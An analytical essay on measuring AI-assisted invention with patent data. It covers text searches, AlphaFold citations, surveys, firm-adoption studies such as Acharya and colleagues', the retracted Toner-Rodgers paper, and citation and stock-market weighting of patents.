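Law firms want their clients to keep private records of AI use. Eckert Seamans' *Intellectual Property Update* (2025) advises companies to log prompts, changes and human selections, and to ask their researchers how they used AI, so that they can prove human conception if someone challenges the patent. Much of the information an analyst wants may therefore be in company files. Even those files may not settle who invented what. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes development records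 that show plenty of human activity but not which person conceived the claimed invention.

Some applicants have reasons to mention AI. If a new compound resembles known ones, the applicant has to show that it was not obvious, and IPKat suggests it could help if an AI system discovered an unexpected benefit. Companies that sell AI or use it to attract investors also want the publicity, though they can get it outside the patent. Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company, uses one AI system, PandaOmics, to look for disease targets and another, Chemistry42, to design molecules. Its scientists wrote in *Nature Biotechnology* that they had found the target of their leading drug by giving the task to PandaOmics. The law firm Steptoe notes that the company's patents list only people as inventors.

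### Searching the description

Because there is no official record of AI use, analysts have to infer it. The most direct way is to use a keyword list or a language model to search the full text of patents in every field for statements that an AI model generated, ranked or screened the candidates. This produces a set of patents whose applicants appear to say that AI helped.

False positives come mainly from stock phrases. A drafter may write that "suitable compounds may be identified using machine learning" to cover future possibilities, even though the inventors didn't use it. Tense is a useful clue, because US applicants are supposed to use the past tense only for work they actually did. "We screened 4,000 compounds with a neural network" is therefore much better evidence of AI use than "compounds may be screened". A search also has to exclude patents on AI itself, because their descriptions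 often mention models that generate and rank things as part of the invention.

False negatives are probably the larger problem, since a text search misses every applicant who used AI but doesn't mention it. They can also distort the trend. Suppose the share of inventions made with AI rises from 10% to 40% over five years, while the share of those applicants who mention it falls from 50% to 10%, because lawyers advise against it or AI has become too ordinary to mention. A perfect text search would find AI in 5% of patents at the start and 4% at the end, even though the true share had quadrupled.

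Researchers studying drug patents can select them by company when the descriptions don't mention AI. Janet Freilich and Arti Rai did this in a 2025 article in *Science*, using more than 100 AI-drug companies. IPKat's response, *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), notes that these companies included about as many compounds in their patents as other drug companies did. In a later study, *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (2026), Freilich and Rai conclude that such patents show evidence of scientific progress.

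Selecting patents by company catches inventions whose descriptions never mention AI, but it also counts molecules that chemists at an AI company designed by hand, and it misses AI use at ordinary drug companies. Comparing AI companies with "non-AI" companies also becomes less informative as AI spreads, because more of the "non-AI" group uses AI too.

### Following citations to AlphaFold

A patent may cite an AI tool or the paper that introduced it. AlphaFold 2 is the best test of using these citations to track AI because it is famous, widely used and easy to identify. Google DeepMind released it in 2021 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which researchers previously worked out through slow and expensive experiments. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) traced the papers that cite AlphaFold, the papers that cite those papers, and the patents that cite any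 of them. *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s* (Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported Google DeepMind's own figure.

| Link to AlphaFold | Patents |
|---|---|
| Cites one of the three core AlphaFold papers | 138 |
| Cites a paper that cites a core paper | 607 |
| Cites a paper further along the chain | 2,537 |
| Mentions AlphaFold (successful applications, Google DeepMind's count) | more than 400 |

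The summary of the same study gives different figures, with 100 patents for the second row and 3,800 patent citations for the third. The 3,800 citations are consistent with the table because one patent can cite several papers, but the 100 patents are hard to reconcile with the table's 607.

All of these numbers are small for a tool that more than 3.3 million people have used and more than 40,000 papers have cited. Delay explains part of this, because a drug project that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2022 may take years to produce a patent. But applicants also have little reason to cite the tool. They have to report earlier work that bears on whether their invention is new. A protein structure looked up in a free database often has no bearing on that, so a citation count will miss applicants who used one but had no need to report it.

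Citations also produce false positives. A patent can cite AlphaFold as background or as a rival method. The patents that cite papers directly linked to AlphaFold are concentrated in areas such as machine learning and genetic engineering, so some of them probably cover AI itself. Drugs and therapies dominate further along the citation chain, but the link there is weaker because an inventor who cites a paper that cites AlphaFold may never have looked at AlphaFold itself.

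For some papers, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could tell whether the authors had used AlphaFold as a method or only mentioned it. They found no significant difference in patent citations between the two groups. If patent citations tracked real use, the papers that used AlphaFold as a method should have received more.

Their statistical comparison does show a link between AlphaFold and patents. Papers that build on AlphaFold received 36.8% more patent citations than other structural biology papers, after adjustment for differences such as field and date. The difference was 34.2% for laboratories and 22.6% for individual researchers. Google DeepMind (2025) summarizes this by saying that research linked to AlphaFold is significantly more likely to be cited by a patent than typical work in the field.

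That is accurate, but other new methods, including some that did not use AI, did about as well in most of the comparisons. One plausible explanation is that strong laboratories adopt new methods early and also do work that companies want to patent. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson adjusted for past publication records but say they can't rule this out. Without adjustment, papers that cite AlphaFold directly averaged 0.024 patent citations, compared with 0.143 for papers that cite other leading AI methods, though the papers citing AlphaFold were newer and had less time to be cited.

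Records of protein structures show AlphaFold's use much more clearly than patents do. Scientists who determine a structure by X-ray crystallography often need a rough model, or template, to start from, and the public database of structures lets them record which one they used. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, by the end of the period studied, more than half of new structures for proteins with no experimentally solved relative used AlphaFold templates.

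Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development was moving towards the same proteins. The low patent counts may therefore partly reflect a real lack of new drugs, as well as missing citations, and patent data alone cannot separate the two.

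### Looking for inventors with AI skills

Another method is to list inventors who hold AI patents, have published AI papers or mention machine learning in their job profiles, then look for their names on patents in other fields. For example, a patent on a new alloy counts as a possible AI-assisted invention if one of its inventors is a machine-learning specialist.

An AI specialist among a patent's named inventors can suggest that AI was used, even if the description never mentions it. But the specialist may have contributed something unrelated, and two people with the same name can create a false match. Specialists may also be missing from the list, because the law counts only people who helped conceive the invention as inventors. A data scientist who screened candidate alloys but did not help conceive the patented one should not be named, however important the screening was.

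Counting patents that list AI specialists among their inventors worked better when using AI in a laboratory meant building a model. A chemist today can question a language model or look up an AlphaFold structure without any training in AI, so the count could fall even as AI use becomes universal. Drug Discovery News reports a related complaint from Insilico's general counsel that the USPTO's 2024 examples were too simple for real drug programmes. Those programmes pass results between several AI platforms and teams of chemists, biologists and data scientists, so a list of inventors is a poor record of who or what did the work.

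### Asking inventors and R&D managers

An analyst can survey the inventors of a random sample of recent patents, asking what AI did for each invention, which the other methods try to infer. The answers give an estimated share of AI-assisted inventions, with a margin of error. Inventors have answered detailed questions about individual patents before, as in the 2005 survey on unused patents.

Managers can also report on inventions that their companies never filed, but they know less than inventors about daily lab work. They may exaggerate AI use if investors expect it, or play it down if their lawyers are worried. Inventors forget, and they are no more likely than patent examiners to agree on what counts as AI. A survey will also give the wrong share of inventions made with AI if heavy users of AI are more or less likely than others to reply.

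Even a small survey could make the other methods more useful. Suppose 300 of 1,000 surveyed inventors say that AI proposed or screened the candidates for their invention, and a text search flags 60 of those 300 patents. The search has a recall of 20%, and an analyst who also knows its precision can correct its count across millions of patents. Researchers would have to repeat the survey every year or two, because recall will change as applicants become more or less willing to mention AI.

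### Microsoft's battery electrolyte

Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, used AI to look for new materials for solid-state batteries. They cut 32.6 million candidates to 18, which took 80 hours according to eeNews Europe's *Solid state battery electrolyte enables sodium and lithium battery*. The work led to an electrolyte that uses both sodium and lithium, a combination researchers had thought would not work. Microsoft filed a patent application, US 2025/0105343 A1.

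Whether a text search identifies an application like this as AI-assisted depends on how the drafters wrote it. Claims to an electrolyte would normally specify its elements and their proportions, and the description can give a laboratory recipe for the material without mentioning the 32.6 million candidates.

If the drafters mention the screening, a search for "machine learning" near "screened" should find the patent. A search for AI patents might also find it but put it in the wrong category, since its subject is a battery material. If the drafters leave the screening out, both searches miss the patent, and the electrolyte looks like the product of ordinary laboratory work. They could do so without weakening the case that the material was not obvious, because they could point to the earlier belief that sodium and lithium would not work together.

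Even a full account of the screening would leave out much of what a forecaster wants to know. The screening cut 32.6 million candidates to 18, or about one in 1.8 million, but no chemist would have tested the rest by hand. Without AI, researchers would have used their experience to choose a few dozen materials, and might have found this one later or never. The screening also combined AI models with conventional physics simulations, so AI did not do all of the narrowing. And a patent on one success doesn't show how many similar searches found nothing.

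In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that nobody has fully conceived a compound until someone has made it. Under that doctrine, scientists who made and tested the electrolyte could be its inventors even if software had put it on the list.

Outsiders know about the screening because Microsoft publicised it, and Microsoft sells Azure Quantum Elements, the software used for the screening. A battery company that rented the same software would have less reason to tell anyone. Famous examples of AI-assisted invention therefore come disproportionately from companies that sell AI, so they are a poor guide to how common such invention is elsewhere.

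### A disclosure field on the application form

Patent offices could simply ask. US applicants already have to state in the patent if federal money supported the invention, and a field for AI could work in a similar way. A box that asked "Did you use AI?" would soon be useless, because nearly everyone would tick it, including people who had only used a chatbot to tidy up their notes. More useful questions would be:

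- At which stages did you use AI: choosing the problem, proposing candidates, ranking them, planning experiments or analysing results?
- Did any feature in the claims first appear in the output of an AI system?
- What did people do with that output before filing: select from it, change it, make it or test it?
- Which system did you use, and which version?
- Did a language model write any of the application?

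Answers to the first question would let analysts follow automation stage by stage, with stages that fit the divisions forecasters use for AI research. Answers to the second would come closest to showing whether AI did the inventing, and the last question separates AI-drafted applications from AI-assisted inventions.

Applicants would object strongly, because a "yes" to the second question could help a competitor argue that no human conceived the invention. A false "no" could be worse, since US courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately misled the office. Lawyers would probably give vague answers that covered every possibility. Litigators are already preparing to defend AI use by arguing that the tools worked like any other software and created no duty to disclose, as Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* recommends,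 and a detailed form would make that argument harder.

Companies would also be reluctant to tell competitors which tools work. Examiners could not check the answers without internal records, and the EPO does not check whether the named inventors are the right ones. Large research programmes would struggle to fit a description of months of work with several AI systems into a few boxes.

Legislators could meet the main objection by keeping the answers confidential, barring their use in court and publishing only totals. Congress could also remove much of the risk by letting owners apply without naming inventors, as some US patent lawyers have proposed. Analysts would then lose the names they use to count inventors and follow their careers. A cheaper option is to put the questions to a random sample of applicants, with the same legal protection. With 2,000 replies, the margin of error would be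 about two percentage points, small enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of inventions that began with an AI system's output.

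## Studies of patenting after firms adopt AI

Patents rarely record whether AI helped with an invention, so some economists instead check whether companies that start using AI go on to file more patents than companies that don't. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) did this for 2,600 listed US companies in *AI and Productivity*. They estimate that adopters filed about 19% more patents three years later than they would have without AI. But the number of inventors on those patents also rose by about 14%, so it is unclear how much more inventive each person became.

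### Dating AI adoption

The adoption dates come from SWZD, a firm that tracks the software and hardware at other companies' sites. It interviews senior IT managers, reads job adverts and websites, and buys customer lists from vendors. Acharya and colleagues counted a company as an adopter from the year an AI product first appeared at any of its sites. These products include toolkits for building machine-learning models, such as TensorFlow and scikit-learn, and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. The sample stops in 2021 to leave time for the patents to be granted, so it doesn't include ChatGPT.

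By then 518 of the 2,600 companies had adopted AI, the earliest in 2016. The sample leaves out financial companies, very small ones and any that filed no patents between 2011 and 2021. In those years, the companies in the sample applied for 791,040 patents that the USPTO later granted.

The study's weakest point is that an installation shows only that someone at the company had AI software, and they may not have been a researcher. A supermarket chain that bought a machine-learning service to predict milk sales would count as an adopter. Adoption was most common in transport (45% of companies), entertainment (39%) and retail (37%), where pricing and logistics are more obvious uses for machine learning than invention. Only 23 of the 470 drug companies (about 5%) adopted AI, so we can learn little about drug discovery from the results.

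### Difference-in-differences

Firms that adopted AI filed an average of 66 patents a year, compared with 9 for firms that never did. Adopters were also much larger, so a direct comparison would mostly measure size. Difference-in-differences instead compares how much each group's patenting changed.

Suppose a company filed 100 patents a year before adopting AI and 150 afterwards, while companies without AI went from 40 to 50. Their filings rose by 25%, so the adopter would presumably have reached 125 without AI. It filed 20% more than that, and the method attributes the difference to AI.

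This only works if adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison group, an assumption called parallel trends. Economists can't observe what adopters would have done without AI, but they can check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before adoption. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference in those years. The gap in patents became significant about two years after adoption.

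A further problem is that companies adopted AI in different years. A standard regression would partly compare companies that adopted in 2018 with companies that adopted in 2016. If AI was still pushing up the earlier adopters' patents, the later adopters would look worse than they should. Acharya and colleagues avoided this with a *stacked* design:

1. They grouped adopters into cohorts by year of adoption.
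2. For each cohort, they built a separate dataset of those adopters and the companies that had not yet adopted AI, covering up to five years either side.
3. They combined the datasets and estimated one average effect, comparing companies only with others in the same dataset.

The model is:

**expected patents = exp(β × AI + company effect + year effect)**

The variable "AI" is 1 once a company has adopted AI and 0 before. The company effect controls for anything about a company that doesn't change over time, and the year effect controls for anything that affects every company that year, such as a recession. Adoption multiplies expected patents by exp(β). Three years after adoption, β is 0.175, so expected patents are 19.1% higher (exp(0.175) = 1.191). The statistical margin of error is about 10% to 28%.

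Because the patent data end in 2021, only companies that adopted AI by 2018 have a third year to measure. The 19% figure therefore applies to early adopters, whose third-year patents date from 2019 to 2021. If companies without AI cut research more than adopters did during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting difference in patenting as an effect of AI.

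### More patents and more inventors

The table converts the study's main estimates into percentages. Each is a change relative to companies that had not adopted AI.

| Outcome | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | +14.0% | +16.1% | +19.1% |
| Citations per patent, relative to its year and field | +30.3% | +31.9% | +39.2% |
| Patents per inventor | +15.5% | +18.1% | +17.6% |
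| Patents per dollar of R&D | +17.5% | +16.1% | +18.1% |
| Inventors per patent (team size) | +15.3% | +16.2% | +16.6% |
| Number of inventors | +8.0% | +9.9% | +13.5% |

One rival explanation, which the figures partly support, is that adopters simply put more people and money into research. By the third year, adopters had 13.5% more inventors, and their R&D spending had risen by 0.6% of total assets, about an eighth of what they typically spent. Their total workforce and physical investment did not change significantly, so they seem to have shifted resources towards research.

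Patents grew by 19.1% and the number of inventors by 13.5%, so companies got only about 5% more patents per inventor (1.191 / 1.135 ≈ 1.05). On this rough calculation, most of the rise in patents came from having more inventors.

But an "inventor" in these data is anyone named on a patent the company filed that year. If AI helps an engineer make her first patentable invention, she joins the count even though the company has hired nobody. Subtracting her contribution would remove part of AI's effect. Even if adoption caused the entire rise in patents, the gain per researcher could be from about 5% to 19%. Records of how many research staff each company employed would narrow that range.

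### Why the reported productivity gain is so much larger

Acharya and colleagues report that patents per inventor rose by 17.6%, far more than 5%. The figures differ partly because large companies dominate the totals, while an average of ratios gives a company with five inventors about as much weight as one with 5,000.

The other reason is that Acharya and colleagues entered a zero wherever a measure was missing. A company that filed no patents in 2019 therefore has zero patents per inventor and an average team size of zero for that year. The estimates for patents, patents per inventor and team size all use the same 38,245 observations, so all three must include the years without patents.

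Suppose every team always has three people, and adopters go from filing patents in 80% of years to 92%. If years without patents count as zero, average team size rises 15%, from 2.4 to 2.76, even though no team has grown.

This could explain why so many different measures rose by similar amounts: team size by 16.6%, claims per patent by 17.5%, the specialisation of individual inventors by 16.0% and the range of skills within teams by 15.3%. The simpler explanation is that adopters had fewer years without patents than the comparison group, though AI might have changed all of these measures at once. Fewer years without patents would still be a real difference, but it would not show that inventors had become more productive or teams larger. Repeating the analysis with only the years in which companies filed patents would help to separate the two explanations, though it would also change which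 companies are in the sample.

### How well the 19% holds up

Acharya and colleagues tested their result in several ways, and the size of the effect depends a good deal on the test.

| Version of the analysis | Patents after 3 years |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19.1% |
| Comparison with companies that never adopted AI | +28.8% |
| Comparison group reweighted to resemble adopters | +13.8% |
| AI patents left out | +23.6% |
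| Random, fictitious adoption dates | −19.0% |
| University hiring links used to isolate the effect of AI | about 450 times as many |

The reweighted version is probably the most informative. It gives more weight to comparison companies that resembled adopters in size, cash holdings and market value relative to assets. The effect falls to 13.8%, with a margin of error that just includes zero, and the effect on citations falls from 39.2% to 16.5%. Some of the original gap therefore seems to reflect pre-existing differences between adopters and other companies.

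Acharya and colleagues left out AI patents to test whether adopters merely patented more AI. The effect got larger, which suggests that adopters' extra patents were not just AI patents. But the study identified AI patents with the original version of the USPTO dataset, which missed about six in ten AI patents in the USPTO's own test, so many probably stayed in the count.

The test with fictitious dates assigned random adoption years to companies that never adopted AI. The estimated effect should have been close to zero, but it was −19% and statistically significant. The description of the test suggests that the comparison group still included real adopters, treated as if they had never adopted AI. If so, their faster growth would make the fictitious adopters look worse by comparison. Repeating the random draw hundreds of times would show how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the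 one estimated for real adopters.

The estimate in the last row is the hardest to defend. Companies may adopt AI just when a new chief executive pushes for more innovation, and patents would then rise with or without AI. To deal with this, Acharya and colleagues looked for something that made adoption more likely but did not affect patents in any other way. They chose companies' hiring links, as of 2010, with universities that were strong in AI research. The resulting β is 6.118. Taken literally, this means that adopting AI multiplies a company's patents by exp(6.118), or about 454, which would take a company from 10 patents a year to more than 4,500.

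Acharya and colleagues treat this estimate as support for their main result because it is positive and significant. I think it is better evidence that the method failed, because this version has no company effects and so compares companies with one another rather than with their own past. Companies that recruit from strong AI departments probably differ in many ways that affect patenting, and the estimated effect of AI may include the effects of all those differences.

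Even a sound estimate for each company would not show how much invention rose overall. Suppose an adopter hires ten inventors away from a company without AI. The adopter's patents go up and the other company's go down, so the measured gap widens even though the country has no more inventors than before. Acharya and colleagues find some sign of such effects in productivity, which rose by about 9% among adopters relative to other companies but fell by about 0.7% among companies that had not adopted AI.

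### Other signs of adoption: job adverts and AI patents

Before researchers had installation records, they often measured AI adoption through hiring. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina and co-authors, used job adverts that asked for AI skills. According to Acharya and colleagues, it links investment in AI to company growth and new products across many industries, with larger benefits for big companies. Their own study finds no clear difference between large and small companies in the effect on patent numbers, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

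Job adverts miss companies that already employ people with the right skills or recruit them privately. Adverts and counts of inventors with AI skills both became poorer measures of AI adoption once staff could use AI without specialist training, so Babina and co-authors' study is now mainly useful as history.

Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues, in *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, matched companies that had AI patents with similar companies that did not, and followed both from five years before the first AI patent to five years after. To identify AI patents, they hand-labelled 2,000 US patents, used language models to expand the training set to 22,000, and then classified about 7.3 million patents from 1990 to 2024.

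Acharya and colleagues find in preliminary results that productivity rises after a company's first AI patent, and rises further as it accumulates more. Productivity here means output that the company's staff and capital don't explain. They cite an earlier paper from the same research group in which manufacturers with at least one AI patent were about 8% more productive than others. Baviskar and colleagues find that employing former students of leading AI scientists raises productivity by 7 to 13%.

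These results concern inventions about AI, so they are weak evidence on inventions made with AI. A carmaker might patent a vision system for its vehicles, sell more cars and become more productive without changing how its engineers design anything. The outcome measured is also productivity rather than patenting. And a company's first AI patent usually comes after it has hired specialists and funded a project, so the patent may result from a successful strategy rather than mark its start.

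These studies also depend on how AI patents are classified. Baviskar and colleagues count 52,896 AI patents up to 2018 if they require 95% confidence, and 146,952 if they accept 70%. With the looser standard, some companies' first AI patent would come years earlier, which would shift the periods counted as "before" and "after" adoption.

### Generative AI as a method of inventing

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case that generative AI is a method of inventing. They compare it to the microscope, which made research more efficient, and to the electric dynamo, which led to further inventions such as new factory layouts.

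The comparison with the microscope is based on what generative AI can do at each stage of research. Besides repairing imperfect observations, it can analyse large bodies of text, draft literature reviews and grant applications, and simulate equipment that laboratories would otherwise have to build. Some systems attempt the whole research process, from choosing a question to writing the paper. Baily and colleagues assessed systems from 2024 and early 2025, so their doubts about reliability are probably out of date.

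Scientists' heavy use of Claude can overstate how much it contributes to invention. Physical, life and social scientists accounted for 6.4% of use, but tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery made up only 0.9%, and most of those involved building models or making predictions. Scientists' requests for help with emails, for example, count towards the 6.4% but probably don't lead to more inventions.

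The argument is plausible, but it comes with no estimate of how many more inventions companies make. In a footnote, Baily and colleagues say that credible evidence on research efficiency would still be timely. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, are more confident and expect a sustained benefit to productivity, but this is a broad judgement about the technology and doesn't measure its effect on invention.

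### The gap after ChatGPT

None of these studies measures how companies' patenting changed after they adopted generative AI. Acharya and colleagues' patent data end the year before ChatGPT came out. Baviskar and colleagues' patent data run to 2024, but their study is about productivity. Baily and colleagues have recent data on AI use, but not on whether the companies using it patented more.

A similar study for the years since 2022 would be harder. Staff can use a chatbot without telling their employer, and software companies have added generative AI to office programs that nearly everyone already had, so an installation record may give the wrong adoption date or none. Companies without AI are also becoming rare, and those that remain may be unusual in other ways. AI could also increase filings just by helping to draft applications.

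A randomised experiment would solve several of these problems. A company could give an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists first and compare their inventions with those of colleagues still waiting for it. A paper released in late 2024 appeared to report an experiment much like this.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US materials company. The scientists entered the properties they wanted into an AI tool, which suggested candidate recipes for materials. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a materials scientist, the paper claimed that access to the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes.

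Dugan and Lahart describe how the paper was received in their *Wall Street Journal* article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2024, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress the same month. *Nature* covered it soon afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, had both championed it.

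Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, read the paper around the end of the year. The tool seemed to him too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He could think of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor, who began to investigate.

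At the end of January, Corning complained to WIPO about the web address corningresearch.com, which someone could have used to pose as the company. WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it, and Corning won control of the address. In February, Acemoglu and Autor took their concerns to MIT's disciplinary committee.

In *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing privacy law, did not publish its review's findings. Acemoglu and Autor added that the results "should not be relied on in academic or public discussions".

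Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that, after the company tried to pull out, he had faked only the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts of the paper. The scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft. The share of ideas that came from AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57% between the drafts.

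### How the 39% spread

Many economists wanted an estimate like this. They had theoretical reasons to expect AI to speed up research, and they had studies of companies that had chosen to adopt it, but they had little experimental evidence from a working laboratory. The paper seemed to supply that evidence, and its reported effect on patents was easy to quote. Readers could not check the results because the company was anonymous and the data were confidential.

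The finding was also easy to believe. One critic, writing in The BS Detector, saw the press coverage but didn't read the paper at the time, because it seemed unsurprising that scientists with AI would get more done. When he read it later, he found many warning signs. Nearly every outcome gave a clear result, which is rare in a study of something as messy as research. The paper also measured the novelty of materials on a single scale, although novelty means different things for a metal alloy and a polymer. A materials scientist could have spotted this problem quickly, but most of the early readers were economists.

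Corrections also spread more slowly than the claim. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service cited the paper. The Congressional Research Service report is dated 27 March 2025, weeks after MIT began its confidential review. Baily and colleagues also cited it in early versions of their paper, and later added a footnote explaining the problem.

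Forecasters should drop the 39% figure altogether rather than give it a low weight. Even a small or badly designed experiment provides some information, but this figure provides none because it has no trustworthy data behind it. That would remain true even if a real experiment later found something similar. The remaining evidence on patent numbers comes from companies that chose when to adopt AI.

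### From more patents to automation

Companies that adopted AI before 2022 later patented more than similar companies, and Acharya and colleagues' estimates of the difference mostly fall between 14% and 29%. AI may well have caused part of the increase, since it came after adoption and was not limited to technology companies. But the reweighted estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and no experiment supports it.

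Automation is a stronger claim, because it means AI did inventive work that people would otherwise have done. Suppose one company uses AI to design new valves, and another uses it to forecast sales and spends the extra profit on hiring engineers. Both might file 19% more patents, and their installation records would look the same, but only the first has automated any invention.

The growth in inventors does not show whether AI is automating invention either. A company that had automated invention might need fewer people, but automating one stage of research can also raise the demand for people at the next. For example, if AI takes over the screening of possible compounds, a company may hire more chemists to make and test the promising ones.

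To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how tasks were divided between AI and people before and after adoption. Anthropic has figures on how much of its R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and these come closer to showing that division than installation records do.

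## Measuring research productivity from patents

The companies that Acharya and colleagues studied filed more patents after adopting AI, but a patent on a new class of battery and a patent on a slightly better bottle cap each add one to the count. To measure research productivity, an analyst has to weight each patent by its importance and divide the total by the effort behind it:

**research productivity = sum of patent weights / research effort**

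The weights matter because patents are so unequal. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues examined 1.8 million US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. The median patent was cited by 5 later patents and the top 1% by at least 90, while about 16% were cited by none.

### Forward citations

The simplest weight is a patent's number of forward citations, often counted over a fixed period such as five years. Recent patents have had less time to collect citations, so analysts commonly divide by the average for patents from the same year:

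**weight = citations to the patent / average citations to patents granted that year**

A patent with 20 citations in a year when the average is 10 gets a weight of 2.

This correction makes each year's weights average exactly 1, so the weighted total for all patents equals the raw count. If language models helped companies file twice as many patents, each half as important, the weighted total would still double. Corrected citations can show that one company's patents are more important than another's, but not that the average patent has become less important.

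Many citations also come from patent examiners, who add earlier patents that the applicant didn't list. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman reported in 2006 that examiners had added about two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and every citation on 40% of patents. An examiner's citation is decent evidence that two inventions are technically close, but the later inventor may never have heard of the earlier invention. Better search tools could also increase the number of citations without any change in what inventors learn from each other.

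Even an author's own citation may not show that the author used the cited work. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (Li and Bu, 2026) examines citations in the other direction, from scientific papers to patents. Some authors had used the patented technology, but others cited it only as background or to criticise it.

### Are patents becoming less disruptive?

Some researchers use citations to measure whether an invention replaces earlier work or builds on it. Their disruption index, also called the CD index, sorts later patents into those that cite only the invention (F), those that cite both the invention and the earlier patents it cites (B), and those that cite only the earlier patents (R):

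**disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)**

The index runs from −1 to 1. If an invention makes its predecessors obsolete, later inventors should cite it without citing them, and its score should be close to 1.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk found in 2023 that the average score had fallen steeply over several decades for papers and patents. Many readers took this as a sign that researchers were running out of big ideas. If they were right, a later rise in the index might suggest that AI had reversed the trend.

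Critics replied that gaps in the data had produced much of the decline. Suppose 4 later patents cite only a 1980 invention, 6 cite it together with its predecessors, and 10 cite only the predecessors. The invention's score is (4 − 6) / 20, or −0.1. The patent data used in the study begin in 1976, and most of the patents that a 1980 invention cites are older than that. If all of them are missing, the first two groups seem to cite only the invention, the third group drops out of the count, and the score rises to 1. Patents from 2000 have far fewer missing predecessors, so average scores would fall even if inventors worked as before.

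In 2024, Jeffrey Macher and co-authors corrected for the missing patents, and much of the decline disappeared. Other critics pointed out that documents with no recorded references automatically score 1 if anyone cites them, and that such documents have become rarer. Park and colleagues answer that the decline remains when they remove those documents. The dispute is unresolved, but the index is poorly suited to detecting AI's effects in any case. If AI search tools lead applicants to cite more earlier patents, later patents will more often share a reference with the inventions they cite, and scores will fall.

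### The stock market's reaction

Kogan and co-authors use share prices to estimate what a patent is worth to its owner. The USPTO issues patents on Tuesdays, so they look at the company's share price from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the movement of the whole market. They then estimate how much of the remaining change, *R*, is due to the patent:

**patent's share of the return = δR + √δ × σ × φ(x) / Φ(x), where x = √δ × R / σ**

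Here σ is the typical size of price movements caused by other news, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The signal-to-noise ratio, δ, comes from comparing how much prices move in weeks with and without patent grants. It is 0.0145, so patents explain about 1.45% of the variation in returns around a grant. The formula assumes that a patent never reduces a company's value.

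The last step converts the return into dollars:

**value per patent = 2.27 × patent's share of the return × company's market value / patents granted that day**

The change in stock price is multiplied by 2.27 because investors already expect about 56% of applications to succeed, so the grant moves the price by only the remaining 44% of the patent's value (1 / 0.44 = 2.27). The estimated median value of a patent is $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the mean is $10.4 million.

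Kogan and colleagues give examples from Amazon and IBM. Amazon's shares rose 34% in the two days after it received a 2001 patent on recommending products based on shopping carts, which added $900 million to its market value. IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. Later patents cited the patent 21 times, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM's share price fell slightly and the company eventually stopped paying the renewal fees.

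For ordinary patents, though, the change in share price hardly affects the estimate, which depends far more on the company's size, the volatility of its shares and the number of patents it receives on the same day. For example, if a company worth $10 billion receives five patents on one Tuesday and its shares typically move by 4% over three days, the formula values each patent at about $18.4 million if the shares rise 4% and about $16.5 million if they fall 4%.

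This creates two problems when these weights are used to track AI. If investors become excited about AI and a chip company's market value doubles, the estimated value of each new patent doubles too, even if its engineers are no more inventive. The formula also divides one total among all the patents a company is granted on the same day. A large company that receives patents every week could double its number of patents without changing their total estimated value, unless its share price or volatility also changed.

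In *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) show that the method also undervalues the best patents and overvalues the worst. The formula assumes that all of a company's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values, so it shrinks any real difference between groups of those patents. The method also automatically assigns higher values to patents from companies with volatile shares, which distorts comparisons between companies. Arora and colleagues therefore advise against using the estimates to compare companies or groups of patents, but consider them suitable for predicting what happens to a patent later.

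Fang and colleagues make this kind of comparison and find that AI patents are worth more than other patents in both the United States and China. The method would tend to understate such a premium within a single company, but across companies the premium could partly reflect the size and volatility of the technology companies that own many AI patents.

Chemmanur, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *What is the Value of an Innovation?* that investors' reaction to a patent also depends on how much attention they pay to the announcement.

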